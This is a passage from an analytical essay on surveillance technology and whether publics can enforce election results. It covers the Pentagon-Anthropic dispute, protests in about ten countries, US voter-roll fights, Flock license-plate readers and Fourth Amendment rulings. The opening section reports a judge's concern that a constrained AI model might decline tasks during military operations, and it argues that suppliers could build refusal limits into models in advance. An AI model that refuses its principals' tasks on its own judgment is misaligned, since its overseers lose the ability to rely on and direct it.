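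In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. An Anthropic executive had testified that the company could not shut Claude down remotely, according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*. The Pentagon's copy runs on an isolated network with no kill switch, and Anthropic cannot update it without the Pentagon's involvement. This is a good answer to the fear that the company might sabotage an operation, but a weaker one to the fear that the model itself might decline a task.

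Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its decision (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Anthropic argues that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

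The Pentagon still has AI despite the refusal. By June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, and even Lin's August ruling did not require it to keep using Claude, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the rest of the classified work would soon follow. When one supplier refuses, the government can turn to another, just as it can when one soldier refuses. It can also make an example of whoever refuses, and a designation that costs billions may deter other suppliers as the threat of prison deters the sergeant.

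Anthropic's limits have nevertheless survived in part. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon, and Windows on Theory describes an explicit understanding that OpenAI's models will not carry out domestic mass surveillance, even by analysing data about Americans that is for sale. The contract also prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. But it does not cover ICE, the FBI or other domestic law enforcement, and the post cautions that the safeguards OpenAI builds will matter more than the contract's wording.

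The government argues that the military should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, presents this as the central point of the appeals court's ruling. There is also a democratic argument for this position. Voters chose the president and can replace him, but they did not elect Amodei. If Americans want to forbid some use of AI, Congress can pass a law. A company that can withhold a tool from a government it distrusts could also withhold it from one that most voters support. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power and wants others to watch them carefully.

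However, "all lawful purposes" would allow a great deal, including purchases of phone location data like ICE's, because the law lags behind the technology. The democratic argument also gives a supplier no reason to serve a government that has lost an election and will not leave office. By then it may be too late to refuse, since a model on an isolated network will keep running even if its maker objects. A supplier that wants to be able to refuse such a government has to put limits in the contract or the model beforehand, while the government is still legitimate and its case against them is strongest.

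## What happened when watched populations voted or protested against their governments?

Recent events offer a rough check on the theory. The useful facts about each country are how the government watched people, whether they voted or protested anyway, whether the enforcers obeyed orders, and who held power afterwards. Most of the protests began over something other than an election, such as a dress code, a lockdown or a collapsed roof, so few of them directly test whether the public can enforce an election result.

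### Iran and China

After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the law by not covering their hair. Police also used traffic cameras to find cars carrying unveiled women, and texted the owners threats to impound the cars. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that many women kept their hair uncovered anyway. A woman can do this without an organiser or an agreed date, so she hardly faces the coordination problem that holds back a march.

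The cameras did not prevent an uprising either. In January 2026, after protests over the collapse of the currency, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the country's largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the government survived through extreme violence rather than technology. Its forces fired live ammunition, foreign Shia militias helped them, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government acknowledged just over 3,000 deaths. If three million people protested, about one in 1,000 died by the government's count, or one in 100 by the higher estimate.

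So people came out that month despite the cameras, and the government survived because its enforcers obeyed. The foreign fighters may have found it easier to obey, since they were less likely to know anyone in the crowd. How much the cameras helped the government is hard to judge, since recordings could have helped the police find protesters later.

China's health codes gave officials more direct control over movement, because a red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. In June 2022, officials in Henan turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank depositors red, but this only delayed the depositors' protest. The authorities disciplined five officials over the codes. In July, hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The government then began repaying people with small deposits.

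Wider protests followed that autumn. In October a lone protester on Beijing's Sitong Bridge hung banners attacking Xi Jinping. In November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, a city under lockdown, and many Chinese people believed that the restrictions had trapped the victims. Crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests, and some called for Xi to resign.

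On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a case of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people push back, then abruptly loosens it. But they also mention economic and administrative strain, and the virus was spreading despite the lockdowns, so the government might soon have dropped the rules even without protests.

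Meanwhile, the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Several said officers had contacted them because their phones had been near a protest. Before the police took her away in December, Cao Zhixin, a young book editor who had attended a vigil in Beijing, recorded a video asking viewers not to let her and her friends disappear. Everyone in China gained from the end of the lockdowns, but only the protesters risked arrest, so people who noticed this had a good reason to leave the next protest to others. The enforcers obeyed throughout, and Xi stayed in power.

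### Bangladesh and Nepal

Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh fell in August 2024, even though it had a national centre for intercepting calls and messages. Students had begun protesting in July against a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. The government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew. Detectives held six student leaders for several days, during which the six appeared in a video calling off the protests. Other student leaders said the police had forced the six to make the video, and continued protesting. The police had acted too late to pre-empt the protests, because the movement already had more organisers than they were holding.

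The police obeyed orders to shoot. The UN's human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in about three weeks, most of them shot by the security forces. But when crowds prepared to march on the capital, Dhaka, the army's commanders decided not to fire on them, and Hasina fled to India on 5 August. The main opposition party had boycotted the election she won that January, but it ran in the next one, in February 2026, and won, so the protesters had in effect given voters back a choice.

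Nepal's government fell within two days of the first big march. On 4 September 2025 it had blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and WhatsApp, that had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption, but they had experienced it separately, through a bribe or a lost job. The ban affected millions of them on the same day, and they knew that others were affected too. In Fearon's theory, a cancelled election brings people out to protest for the same reason.

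On 8 September thousands of people marched on parliament, and 19 protesters died when police opened fire. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army then took over security in the streets but did not try to restore Oli. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, led an interim government until the election of March 2026.

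The parties in Oli's coalition had won their seats in a genuine election in 2022. A public that can enforce an election result can also remove an elected government between elections. Whether people see that as a coup or as accountability may depend on whether they supported the government.

Hasina and Oli lost power despite shutdowns, arrests and gunfire. But neither had a surveillance system comparable to China's, so their defeats are weak evidence that protesters can overcome one.

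### Who stays at home in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia

Surveillance may change who protests more than whether anyone does. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026), a report for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, compared Turkey, Serbia and Georgia, where protests continued as governments invested in surveillance. Protesters covered their faces, rotated their organisers and split their protests into smaller actions, tactics that Çetinkaya and Lubrani call "self-shielded contestation". Others, who had more to lose, withdrew.

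In Turkey, large protests followed the March 2025 jailing of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival. Legal and administrative penalties often came long after a demonstration or an online post. Students and young activists remained visible, while journalists, academics and public-sector professionals increasingly stayed away or censored themselves. Erdoğan stayed in power, and İmamoğlu remained in jail.

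This follows from the arithmetic of the march. Suppose that half of the people who join a failed march are penalized, and that a student and a teacher dislike the government equally. The student, who would lose 20 if penalized, joins if she thinks the chance of success is above (2 + 10)/(10 + 10), or 60%. The teacher, who would lose her job and pension, a loss of 100, joins only if she thinks the chance is above about 87%.

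A government can run a country longer without its students than without its teachers, clerks and engineers. If these workers withdraw from a movement, it can still fill squares but loses its ability to call an effective strike. However, Çetinkaya and Lubrani do not measure turnout by age or occupation. Young people are often prominent in protests even where there is little surveillance, and Turkey's government can dismiss an academic or prosecute a journalist without using cameras. Their account is plausible, but it can't show how much of the change is due to surveillance.

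In November 2024 the concrete canopy of a newly renovated railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia, collapsed, killing 16 people. Many Serbs blamed corruption, and students led protests that lasted more than a year. Independent observers put the crowd in Belgrade on 15 March 2025 at about 300,000, in a country of fewer than seven million. The government had spent heavily on city cameras and facial recognition, but according to Çetinkaya and Lubrani it relied on control of the media, administrative delay and selective pressure rather than mass arrests. The prime minister resigned, but President Aleksandar Vučić, who held the real power, did not. Cameras cannot explain why he stayed in office, because large crowds protested despite them.

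Georgia comes closest to a case where people failed to enforce an election result. In 2023 mass protests forced the government to withdraw a bill that would label organisations with foreign funding as agents of foreign influence. In 2024 the government passed a similar law despite more protests. Çetinkaya and Lubrani report that police filming and other monitoring increased after the first protests succeeded, and suggest that surveillance may reduce later protests more than it reduced the first ones.

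Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, claimed 54% of the vote in the October 2024 parliamentary election. The opposition alleged fraud and refused to take its seats. International observers reported pressure on voters, but nobody established that the opposition had won. Fearon thought this kind of unclear violation was the most dangerous. A citizen who saw the official figure could not tell whether most other Georgians agreed with her, and someone who believed the figure had no reason to protest.

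Larger crowds came out in late November, when the government suspended talks on joining the European Union. Police beat many protesters. The authorities used street cameras to identify people who had blocked the avenue outside parliament, and fined them 5,000 lari each (about $1,800), more than two months' average pay. Smaller crowds protested nightly for more than a year, but Georgian Dream stayed in power. The fines probably discouraged some people, but so did the beatings, the prison sentences and the lack of progress.

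### Lost benefits in Argentina, fines in Hungary

About a week after Javier Milei became president in December 2023, his government threatened to cut off the welfare benefits of people who blocked roads during protests, a long-standing tactic of Argentina's unemployed workers' movements. The security minister, Patricia Bullrich, said the authorities would use cameras to identify those responsible. To carry out the threat, officials would have to match a face to a name and the name to a benefit record, which is a simple form of data fusion.

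Thousands of people still marched in Buenos Aires on 20 December, while police lined the route to keep traffic moving. In April 2024 hundreds of thousands joined a march against cuts to universities. Many were students and professionals who received no benefits that the government could cut, so the second march is little evidence of whether the threat deterred poorer people. Milei's party won the most votes in the legislative elections of October 2025. His government had public support, and protesters had no election result to enforce.

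Crowds joined Hungary's banned Pride march in June 2025 despite the threat of facial recognition and fines, and the police did not try to stop them. But in January 2026 prosecutors charged one of the organisers, Budapest's mayor Gergely Karácsony, over the march. Hungary held a decisive election within a year of the march.

In April 2026, after 16 years in government, Viktor Orbán lost the national election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats. Orbán conceded that night. Facial recognition at protests did not stop Hungarians from voting the government out. This was to be expected, because the ballot is secret and cameras cannot record how people vote.

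It is harder to tell whether popular enforcement played any part in Orbán's decision to leave office, because any of several reasons might have been enough. The Pride march had shown that people would fill Budapest's streets against the government's wishes, and Orbán would have expected far larger crowds if he had refused to leave after such a defeat. But his party kept its seats and the chance to compete again, as Przeworski's theory requires. The police might also not have obeyed an order to keep him in office, and the European Union could have withheld money.

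### Voter files in the United States

The US government's disputes over election data mainly concerned voters rather than protesters. CBS News' *The Trump administration has filed 31 lawsuits seeking states' voter data* (2026) reported that the Justice Department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their unredacted voter rolls, which contain sensitive details that states do not normally publish. President Trump justified his election policies by claiming, without evidence, that illegal voting was tipping elections towards Democrats.

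By October, judges had thrown out the vast majority of the Justice Department's lawsuits for state voter lists, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). In November, a judge rejected the demand for Delaware's list. Every district court had then ruled, and the department had won none of the cases, according to *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade* (Childers, 2026). Appeals could still change this, because district courts are the lowest level of the federal system. Some Republican-led states had supplied their lists without a lawsuit.

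A second dispute concerned SAVE, a federal tool that agencies had long used to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In 2025 the administration adapted it to check the citizenship of all Americans. Several states ran their entire voter lists through it, and it wrongly flagged some foreign-born citizens as possible noncitizens, as Joffe-Block's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026) explains.

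Few noncitizens are on the voter rolls, so false positives can easily outnumber them, as in the search for organisers. Suppose a state has five million registered voters, 500 of them noncitizens, and the tool finds all 500 but wrongly flags one citizen in 1,000. The list will contain about 5,500 names, of which about 5,000 will be eligible voters. Those citizens may have to find a passport or naturalisation certificate before election day to stay on the rolls.

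On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the government could no longer use the revamped tool. She found that Congress had expressly forbidden the government to centralise Americans' identifying information in this way, and that the agencies knew it (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The Justice Department said it would keep defending the system.

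These files could weaken the public's power to enforce election results even if nobody used them to identify protesters. If officials wrongly remove enough voters, the count less accurately reflects what the public wants. A government that has lost could also present a list of 5,500 "noncitizens" as proof of fraud. Most of its supporters could not check the names, and the threat of protest would be weakest because the public would disagree about who had won.

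### Agents at polling places

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many people feared that the administration would send federal agents to polling places. *What to expect at the polling place amid uncertainty over federal agents* (Shur, 2026) described conflicting signals from the federal government. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reported that the administration had not explicitly ruled out sending agents or seizing ballots and voting machines. Ben Hovland, an election commissioner whom Trump had fired, worried that the confusion would discourage people from voting.

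Witnesses in Florida then reported immigration agents outside early voting sites twice in one week. Journalists found that Border Patrol agents seen near one site had come to vote (Terpstra and Freeman, 2026, *Border patrol agents spotted near Florida polling site were there to vote*). A wider review by the broadcaster Scripps News found that agents kept appearing at polling places for reasons unrelated to the election, with no deliberate attempt to interfere with voting (Terpstra, 2026, *Federal agents are ending up at polling places for reasons unrelated to the election*). The review was published on 27 October, a week before most people voted.

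An agent who comes to vote can still frighten someone who has heard that agents might be making arrests. The panopticon bluff works the same way, and the administration would not have had to intend it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many eligible voters stayed away.

Other federal pressure is well documented. Fifield and Elkind reported that in the days before the vote, Trump and his deputies threatened to prosecute election officials who accepted ballots from people the government had identified as likely noncitizens. *Election 2026* (2026), America 2.0's online tracker of risks to the vote, recorded several court interventions. A judge blocked the Department of Homeland Security from sending lists of suspected noncitizens to states, an appeals court restored an order barring threats against election officials, and the Supreme Court refused to set aside 20,000 disputed ballots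 in California.

Election officials spent months preparing for a federal intervention that did not come on Election Day, as Huseman (2026) reported in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*. They did not know whether their preparations had deterred it.

### Did the losers accept the midterm results?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and winning at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026). Trump told the New York Times on election night that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results". Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, promised that Congress would swear in every winner, according to *120th Congress* (America 2.0, 2026).

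Six days after the vote, Trump changed his mind. AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026) reported that, without offering any evidence, he wrote that early votes had arrived in suspiciously large numbers and blamed the voting machines. He did not follow this with anything like his campaign to overturn the 2020 election. By 24 November, Wired judged that he "has broadly appeared to accept the results", as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Deniers Despair* (2026).

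The administration went furthest in Alaska, where a retired teacher named Dan Sullivan had appeared on the ballot beside the Republican senator of the same name. Trump demanded that the state give the senator the votes cast for two minor candidates. The Justice Department sued to block certification, arguing that some voters might have chosen the wrong Sullivan. A judge dismissed the case two days before the election, and the department later dropped its attempt. The Democrat, Mary Peltola, had won by 12,521 votes, and the second Sullivan had received only 4,765 (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). The senator did not accept the result until the day after certification, and he noted that state and federal investigations were still open (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*).

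The New York Times suggested after the US midterms that candidates were failing to concede more often than ever, according to Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026). But a concession is a courtesy that the winner doesn't need in order to take office.

In Colorado, Republican members of six county boards refused to sign the results. One of them, David Brown of Boulder County, said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing but could not verify enough of the system. The refusals had no effect because state law requires only a majority of each board to sign, and the state had already certified the election. Officials who refuse orders can protect an election from a government that wants to overturn it, but they can also obstruct an honest result, which Colorado's majority rule prevents a single official from doing.

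Republicans made far fewer fraud claims than in earlier elections, and people who study elections disagree about why. One explanation is the size of the defeat. Klawans (2026) reported in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* that a Trump adviser told CNN the result was "essentially too big to rig". This fits the model of Little and colleagues, in which a clear defeat shows everyone that a large protest is likely if the loser resists. But David Becker, who runs a nonpartisan election research centre, doubted that the margin mattered much to people who profit from election conspiracy theories.

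Another explanation is that the courts had already stopped most of what the administration tried. Klas's opinion column *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own* (2026) counts at least 34 federal court decisions that stopped its efforts. The explanations are compatible, since judges could protect the count beforehand and the count could then discourage a challenge. None of this coverage shows that fear of mass protest influenced anyone's decision, though politicians seldom admit to it.

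The midterms were also an easier test than a presidential election. Trump lost his majorities in Congress but keeps the presidency, with its command of the armed forces and federal agencies, until January 2029. The handover is still incomplete because the new Congress does not take its seats until 3 January 2027. No large protest was needed to enforce the results, so the election does not show whether plate readers, facial recognition or ICE's files would have kept people away from one.

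### How much these cases can show

In these countries, the outcome followed the behaviour of soldiers and police more closely than the number of cameras. Iran's forces kept shooting and the government survived, while Bangladesh's army refused to shoot and Hasina fled. But this pattern is partly circular, because officers abandon governments they expect to fall. A refusal can be both a sign that the government is already falling and the cause of its fall.

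Ten countries are also too few to separate the effect of surveillance from other differences between them, such as wealth, courts, foreign allies and the government's popularity. The statistical studies of China are better evidence of that effect because they compare many places under one government.

The most serious problem is that these cases are famous because large crowds came out. Suppose 100 protest movements form in countries without modern surveillance and half achieve their aim. Now suppose surveillance stops 60 of the 100 before anyone outside hears of them, and half of the remaining 40 succeed. Surveillance has cut the number of successes from 50 to 20, but an observer who sees only the movements that reached the streets will find a success rate of 50% in both situations and conclude that surveillance makes no difference.

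Cases of successful repression are also easy to overcount, because journalists and human rights groups look for people whom the police identified and punished. They have less reason to write about the thousands who marched past the same cameras and faced no consequences.

Unlike any of the ten governments, Venezuela's plainly lost a national election and then refused to leave. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results. The opposition collected tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that its candidate had won about twice as many votes as Maduro. People protested across the country, so the public signal had worked. The security forces obeyed Maduro and arrested about 2,000 people. The government also asked citizens to report protesters through VenApp, a phone app for reporting problems such as power cuts.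 The protests soon dwindled. Maduro had needed very little AI to stop the public from enforcing the result, and he stayed in office until US forces captured him in January 2026.

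## Have courts, councils and voters been able to limit these systems?

Flock and Palantir both say that elected governments should limit what they sell. In a June 2025 blog post, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that the company relies on "the democratic process" to settle what is acceptable in cities and states. The post followed reports that police had searched Flock's cameras on behalf of ICE and to find a woman who had had an abortion. 404 Media's *How Surveillance Firms Use ‘Democracy’ As a Cover for Serving ICE* calls this appeal to democracy a common refrain among companies that sell to ICE. Palantir and Flock sources, one of whom called the argument "classic double speak", told the site that the companies were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility.

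The argument has some force, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because nobody elected Langley. But people who vote for a mayor haven't approved every search the mayor's police will run, or even heard of most of them. Pflugerville had authorised only a fraction of the agencies that searched its cameras. Police in Lubbock searched for a Tennessee plate on the day of a rally. They answer to voters in Lubbock, and the car's owner probably isn't one of them.

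The companies' appeal to democracy also depends on governments leaving office when voters reject them. Voters who can remove a city council can correct its purchase of a bad system at the next election, but not if a national government can use the system to stay in office after losing. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the limits set before a government decides to defy a vote.

### Cancelled contracts

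Local governments offer the best evidence for Langley's view. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026. Of these, 165 did so in 2026, including 90 in August, four times as many as in July, TechSpot reported. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as cancellations. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, leaves out pauses and changes of supplier but still counted 284 local governments that had cancelled between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Its list includes the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. In November San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

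Flock said in August that new city partnerships had outnumbered "nonrenewals" by about ten to one that year. If its losses were the 165 cities and counties, it must have signed about 1,650 new ones in eight months, a third of the 5,000 or so communities that use its products. But "nonrenewals" may not include cities that ended their contracts early, which account for 21 of the 30 cancellations that the Institute for Justice dates to October. Flock did not say how many customers it had gained, so outsiders can't check the ratio. The ratio also predates the autumn's cancellations and Flock's decision to lay off more than a quarter of its staff.

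Even 284 is less than 6% of 5,000, so most of the network remains. But each city that leaves makes the cameras less useful to the others, because their police have fewer places to search. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing, calling the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Councils may behave like the people in Granovetter's square, each leaving once enough others have gone. This could help explain the sudden rise in August.

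Councils had other reasons too. Hutto, Texas, objected that agencies searching its data did not have to follow its police department's rules. Cumberland, Rhode Island, cancelled after someone sued over a false arrest. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". The ACLU calculates that El Cerrito, California, will save $315,000 over three years. A council that cancels to save money may buy cameras again when it has more.

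Some cities that leave Flock switch directly to a competitor. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reported that privacy experts consider the competitors no better. Other cities have refused to replace Flock with another supplier. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled with Flock and turned down cameras from Axon, and El Paso shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without the council's approval. A rule like El Paso's restricts more than a cancellation does because it applies to every supplier.

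A police department's announcement that it will drop a vendor can also be a bargaining tactic. Los Angeles police said in July that they would not renew their contract with Flock because it gave the company ownership of the city's data. An audit had just found that police investigated 161 car owners in two months whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. But the two sides were still negotiating weeks later, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

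### Unplugging the cameras in Plymouth

Plymouth, Minnesota, where four police cars had boxed in Joel Feder and his wife, voted on 22 September 2026 to stop using Flock's plate readers. The next morning the police chief, Eric Fadden, suspended his officers' accounts and notified the company, and the city later sent a formal cancellation letter. Fadden heard from Flock's local representative but got no reply from its head office or lawyers. The city could not simply take down the cameras, because Flock owns them. After more than a week, Fadden told his staff to unplug them.

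Feder (2026) reported in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract. Flock Ignored It* that Flock's cameras were still on their poles a month after the vote, and that Fadden had no date for their removal. Feder wrote that Flock was refusing to acknowledge the cancellation. According to the chief, Flock had not responded, which might mean that it was refusing or that it had a backlog while losing many contracts at once. Flock did not answer Feder's questions, so its side of the story is missing.

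Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed all 16 of its Flock readers in late October 2025, but a month later the company's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge. According to the City of Cambridge (2025), they were following an old work order that should have been cancelled. The installation seems to have been a clerical error, but it still put cameras on streets where the city had decided to have none.

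Cities could avoid some of this by bargaining harder at the start. According to the memo published by the Berkeley Rent Board, a city has the most leverage before it signs. Once officers have built their work around the platform, the city can't leave without retraining them, rewriting its policies and moving its data, and the company can raise its prices.

### Is looking up a plate a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if they show probable cause and describe what they want to search. But these rules apply only if what the police do counts as a search, which courts usually decide by whether it intrudes on privacy that people can reasonably expect. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether typing a license plate number into a database is a search.

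Supreme Court precedents can support either side on whether police conduct a search when they use license plate readers. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that police did not conduct a search when they followed a car using a hidden radio beeper, because people on public roads can't expect their journeys to be private. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that people can expect privacy in the whole of their movements, so police conduct a search when they obtain the location records that phone companies keep. Plate readers track cars on public roads, as the police did in *Knotts*, but they also record everyone and let police look up past movements, as the phone records did in *Carpenter*.

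In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The government argued that obtaining data for such a short period was not a search. The Court disagreed, noting that even brief monitoring can reveal someone's political and religious associations.

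Police could draw the same circle around a demonstration, so the ruling gives protesters some protection. It is unclear how much, because the Court left it to a lower court to decide whether this warrant was good enough. A later ruling may still let police obtain the records of everyone near a march if somebody there committed a crime. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, reported that a federal judge in Mississippi had already relied on *Chatrie* to reject "tower dumps", in which police collect data on every phone that connected to a cell tower.

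### Fifty sightings in a month

The first major test for plate readers began with a traffic stop on a highway near Tulsa, Oklahoma. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff, Freddie Alaniz, saw a Mazda with California plates drive past and looked it up in Flock's database. He gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, but according to Reason, a libertarian magazine, he had not yet seen a violation and had nothing to investigate. The database returned more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for a traffic offence, asked about her travels and held her until a police dog arrived. Officers then found methamphetamine in the car.

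On 1 October Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence, ruling that both the longer stop and the plate search were unconstitutional. She called Flock's system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". She answered the argument that anyone can see a car on a public road by saying that people carry their phones in public too. She was troubled that police could record everybody's whereabouts over a long period and use the records for any purpose. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, pointed out that three other federal courts in Oklahoma had reached the opposite conclusion.

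Most judges still side with the police. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a claim that San Jose's readers violated the state's constitution. In November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He held that Flock's database gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location", and that a court may not speculate about what the system might do in future, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Flock Safety makes a similar case in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), describing its records as separate still images taken at fixed places.

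Lewis has a point about quantity. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while the phone records in *Carpenter* logged a person's location about 101 times a day and Google's records about 720 times. But the Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies no matter how little the police learn. The disagreement is therefore about whether the amendment covers plate records at all, which neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court above Hill has decided.

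An appeal from Virginia might show whether courts will limit these systems. In January, Judge Mark Davis upheld Norfolk's use of 176 license plate readers because he did not think the network was extensive enough to violate anyone's rights, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. He warned that it could violate rights in the future, WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026) reported. This approach lets a city keep adding cameras until a judge decides it has too many, and by then its police will have come to depend on them.

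Even Hill's reasoning might not protect protesters. She objected to a month's record of one driver's movements, but police need only one sighting of each car to learn which cars were near a square on Saturday afternoon. That search is much more like Lewis's snapshot, and it is the one that most endangers a protest. It may be among the last to require a warrant unless other judges apply what *Chatrie* said about short periods to license plates as well as phones.

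Winning in court also helps some people more than others. Kyle benefited because prosecutors could no longer use the evidence against her. An observer who loses a place in Global Entry, or a teacher passed over for promotion after a march, has no trial where a judge could exclude evidence. Even in a criminal trial, prosecutors can sometimes use evidence from an illegal search if the police acted in good faith. The trial judge in *Chatrie* allowed this despite finding that the warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment.

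Some opponents of the cameras have turned to state constitutions, which state courts can read as giving more protection than the federal constitution. In May 2026 two residents of Boulder, Colorado, sued the city's police chief on behalf of drivers there, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Freeman v. Redfearn* (2026). They argue that photographing and tracking every vehicle on the city's roads violates Colorado's ban on unreasonable searches. If they won, Boulder would have to change how it uses its cameras, but Colorado's constitution does not control how federal agents use their own cameras.

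### Three minutes or 21 days

State legislatures can restrict plate readers without waiting for a court to rule that using them is a search. According to the ACLU, the strictest retention law, New Hampshire's, requires police to delete plate data unconnected to a crime within three minutes. That leaves time to check each passing car against a list of stolen vehicles and send an alert, but police can't search afterwards for everyone who drove by (breached.company, 2026). They could still put an organiser's plate on the list and get an alert when the car passes, so the law protects a crowd better than it protects people the police already know.

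Washington State's new law lets police keep license plate data for 21 days. It bans plate readers near clinics and places of worship and forbids police from using them for immigration enforcement. But 21 days is long enough to cover the three weekly marches in the earlier example.

Laws on sharing are harder to enforce. Mountain View's police, for example, discovered that federal agencies had been able to search their cameras. The Institute for Justice also wants a warrant requirement. An officer who typed "protest veh" would then have to persuade a judge that the car was connected to a crime. Experts told Smalley that plate readers would be much less useful to police if searches over long periods needed a warrant, which helps explain why police departments resist the idea.

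Two Republican governors moved faster than most legislatures. On 28 August 2026 Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had quietly spent $30 million on them from a tax on car insurance. Three days later Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways. The state's governor, Ron DeSantis, had said he did not want "a digital AI surveillance state". These state decisions caused some of the local cancellations that followed. Live Oak, Florida, gave up its cameras after the state banned them from state roadsides, and Hewitt, Texas, did so after losing state funding.

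On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a federal bill to ban plate readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* (2026). Fortune's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026) calls Flock a bipartisan target. The cameras may have united people across parties because they record every driver, so conservatives have as much reason to object as liberals. By contrast, the files that ICE agents made on observers in Maine concern far fewer people, most of whom were protesting against a policy that many other voters support.

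### What voters will accept

Voters are less protective of protesters than the campaign against Flock might suggest. In a five-country survey experiment that David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz published in 2025, about 41% of Americans approved of a system that could identify people at an "unauthorized" protest, the lowest share in any of the five countries. Approval was 33% among Americans under 30 and 51% among those over 60, who are more likely to vote.

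The survey's wording may have raised these figures. It described a system for prosecuting people who "violate law and order", and respondents could imagine whichever protest they liked least. Karpa suggests Democrats may have been thinking of the Capitol attack and Republicans of Black Lives Matter. That would explain why liberals (43%) and conservatives (40%) gave such similar answers in 2022, when a Democrat was president.

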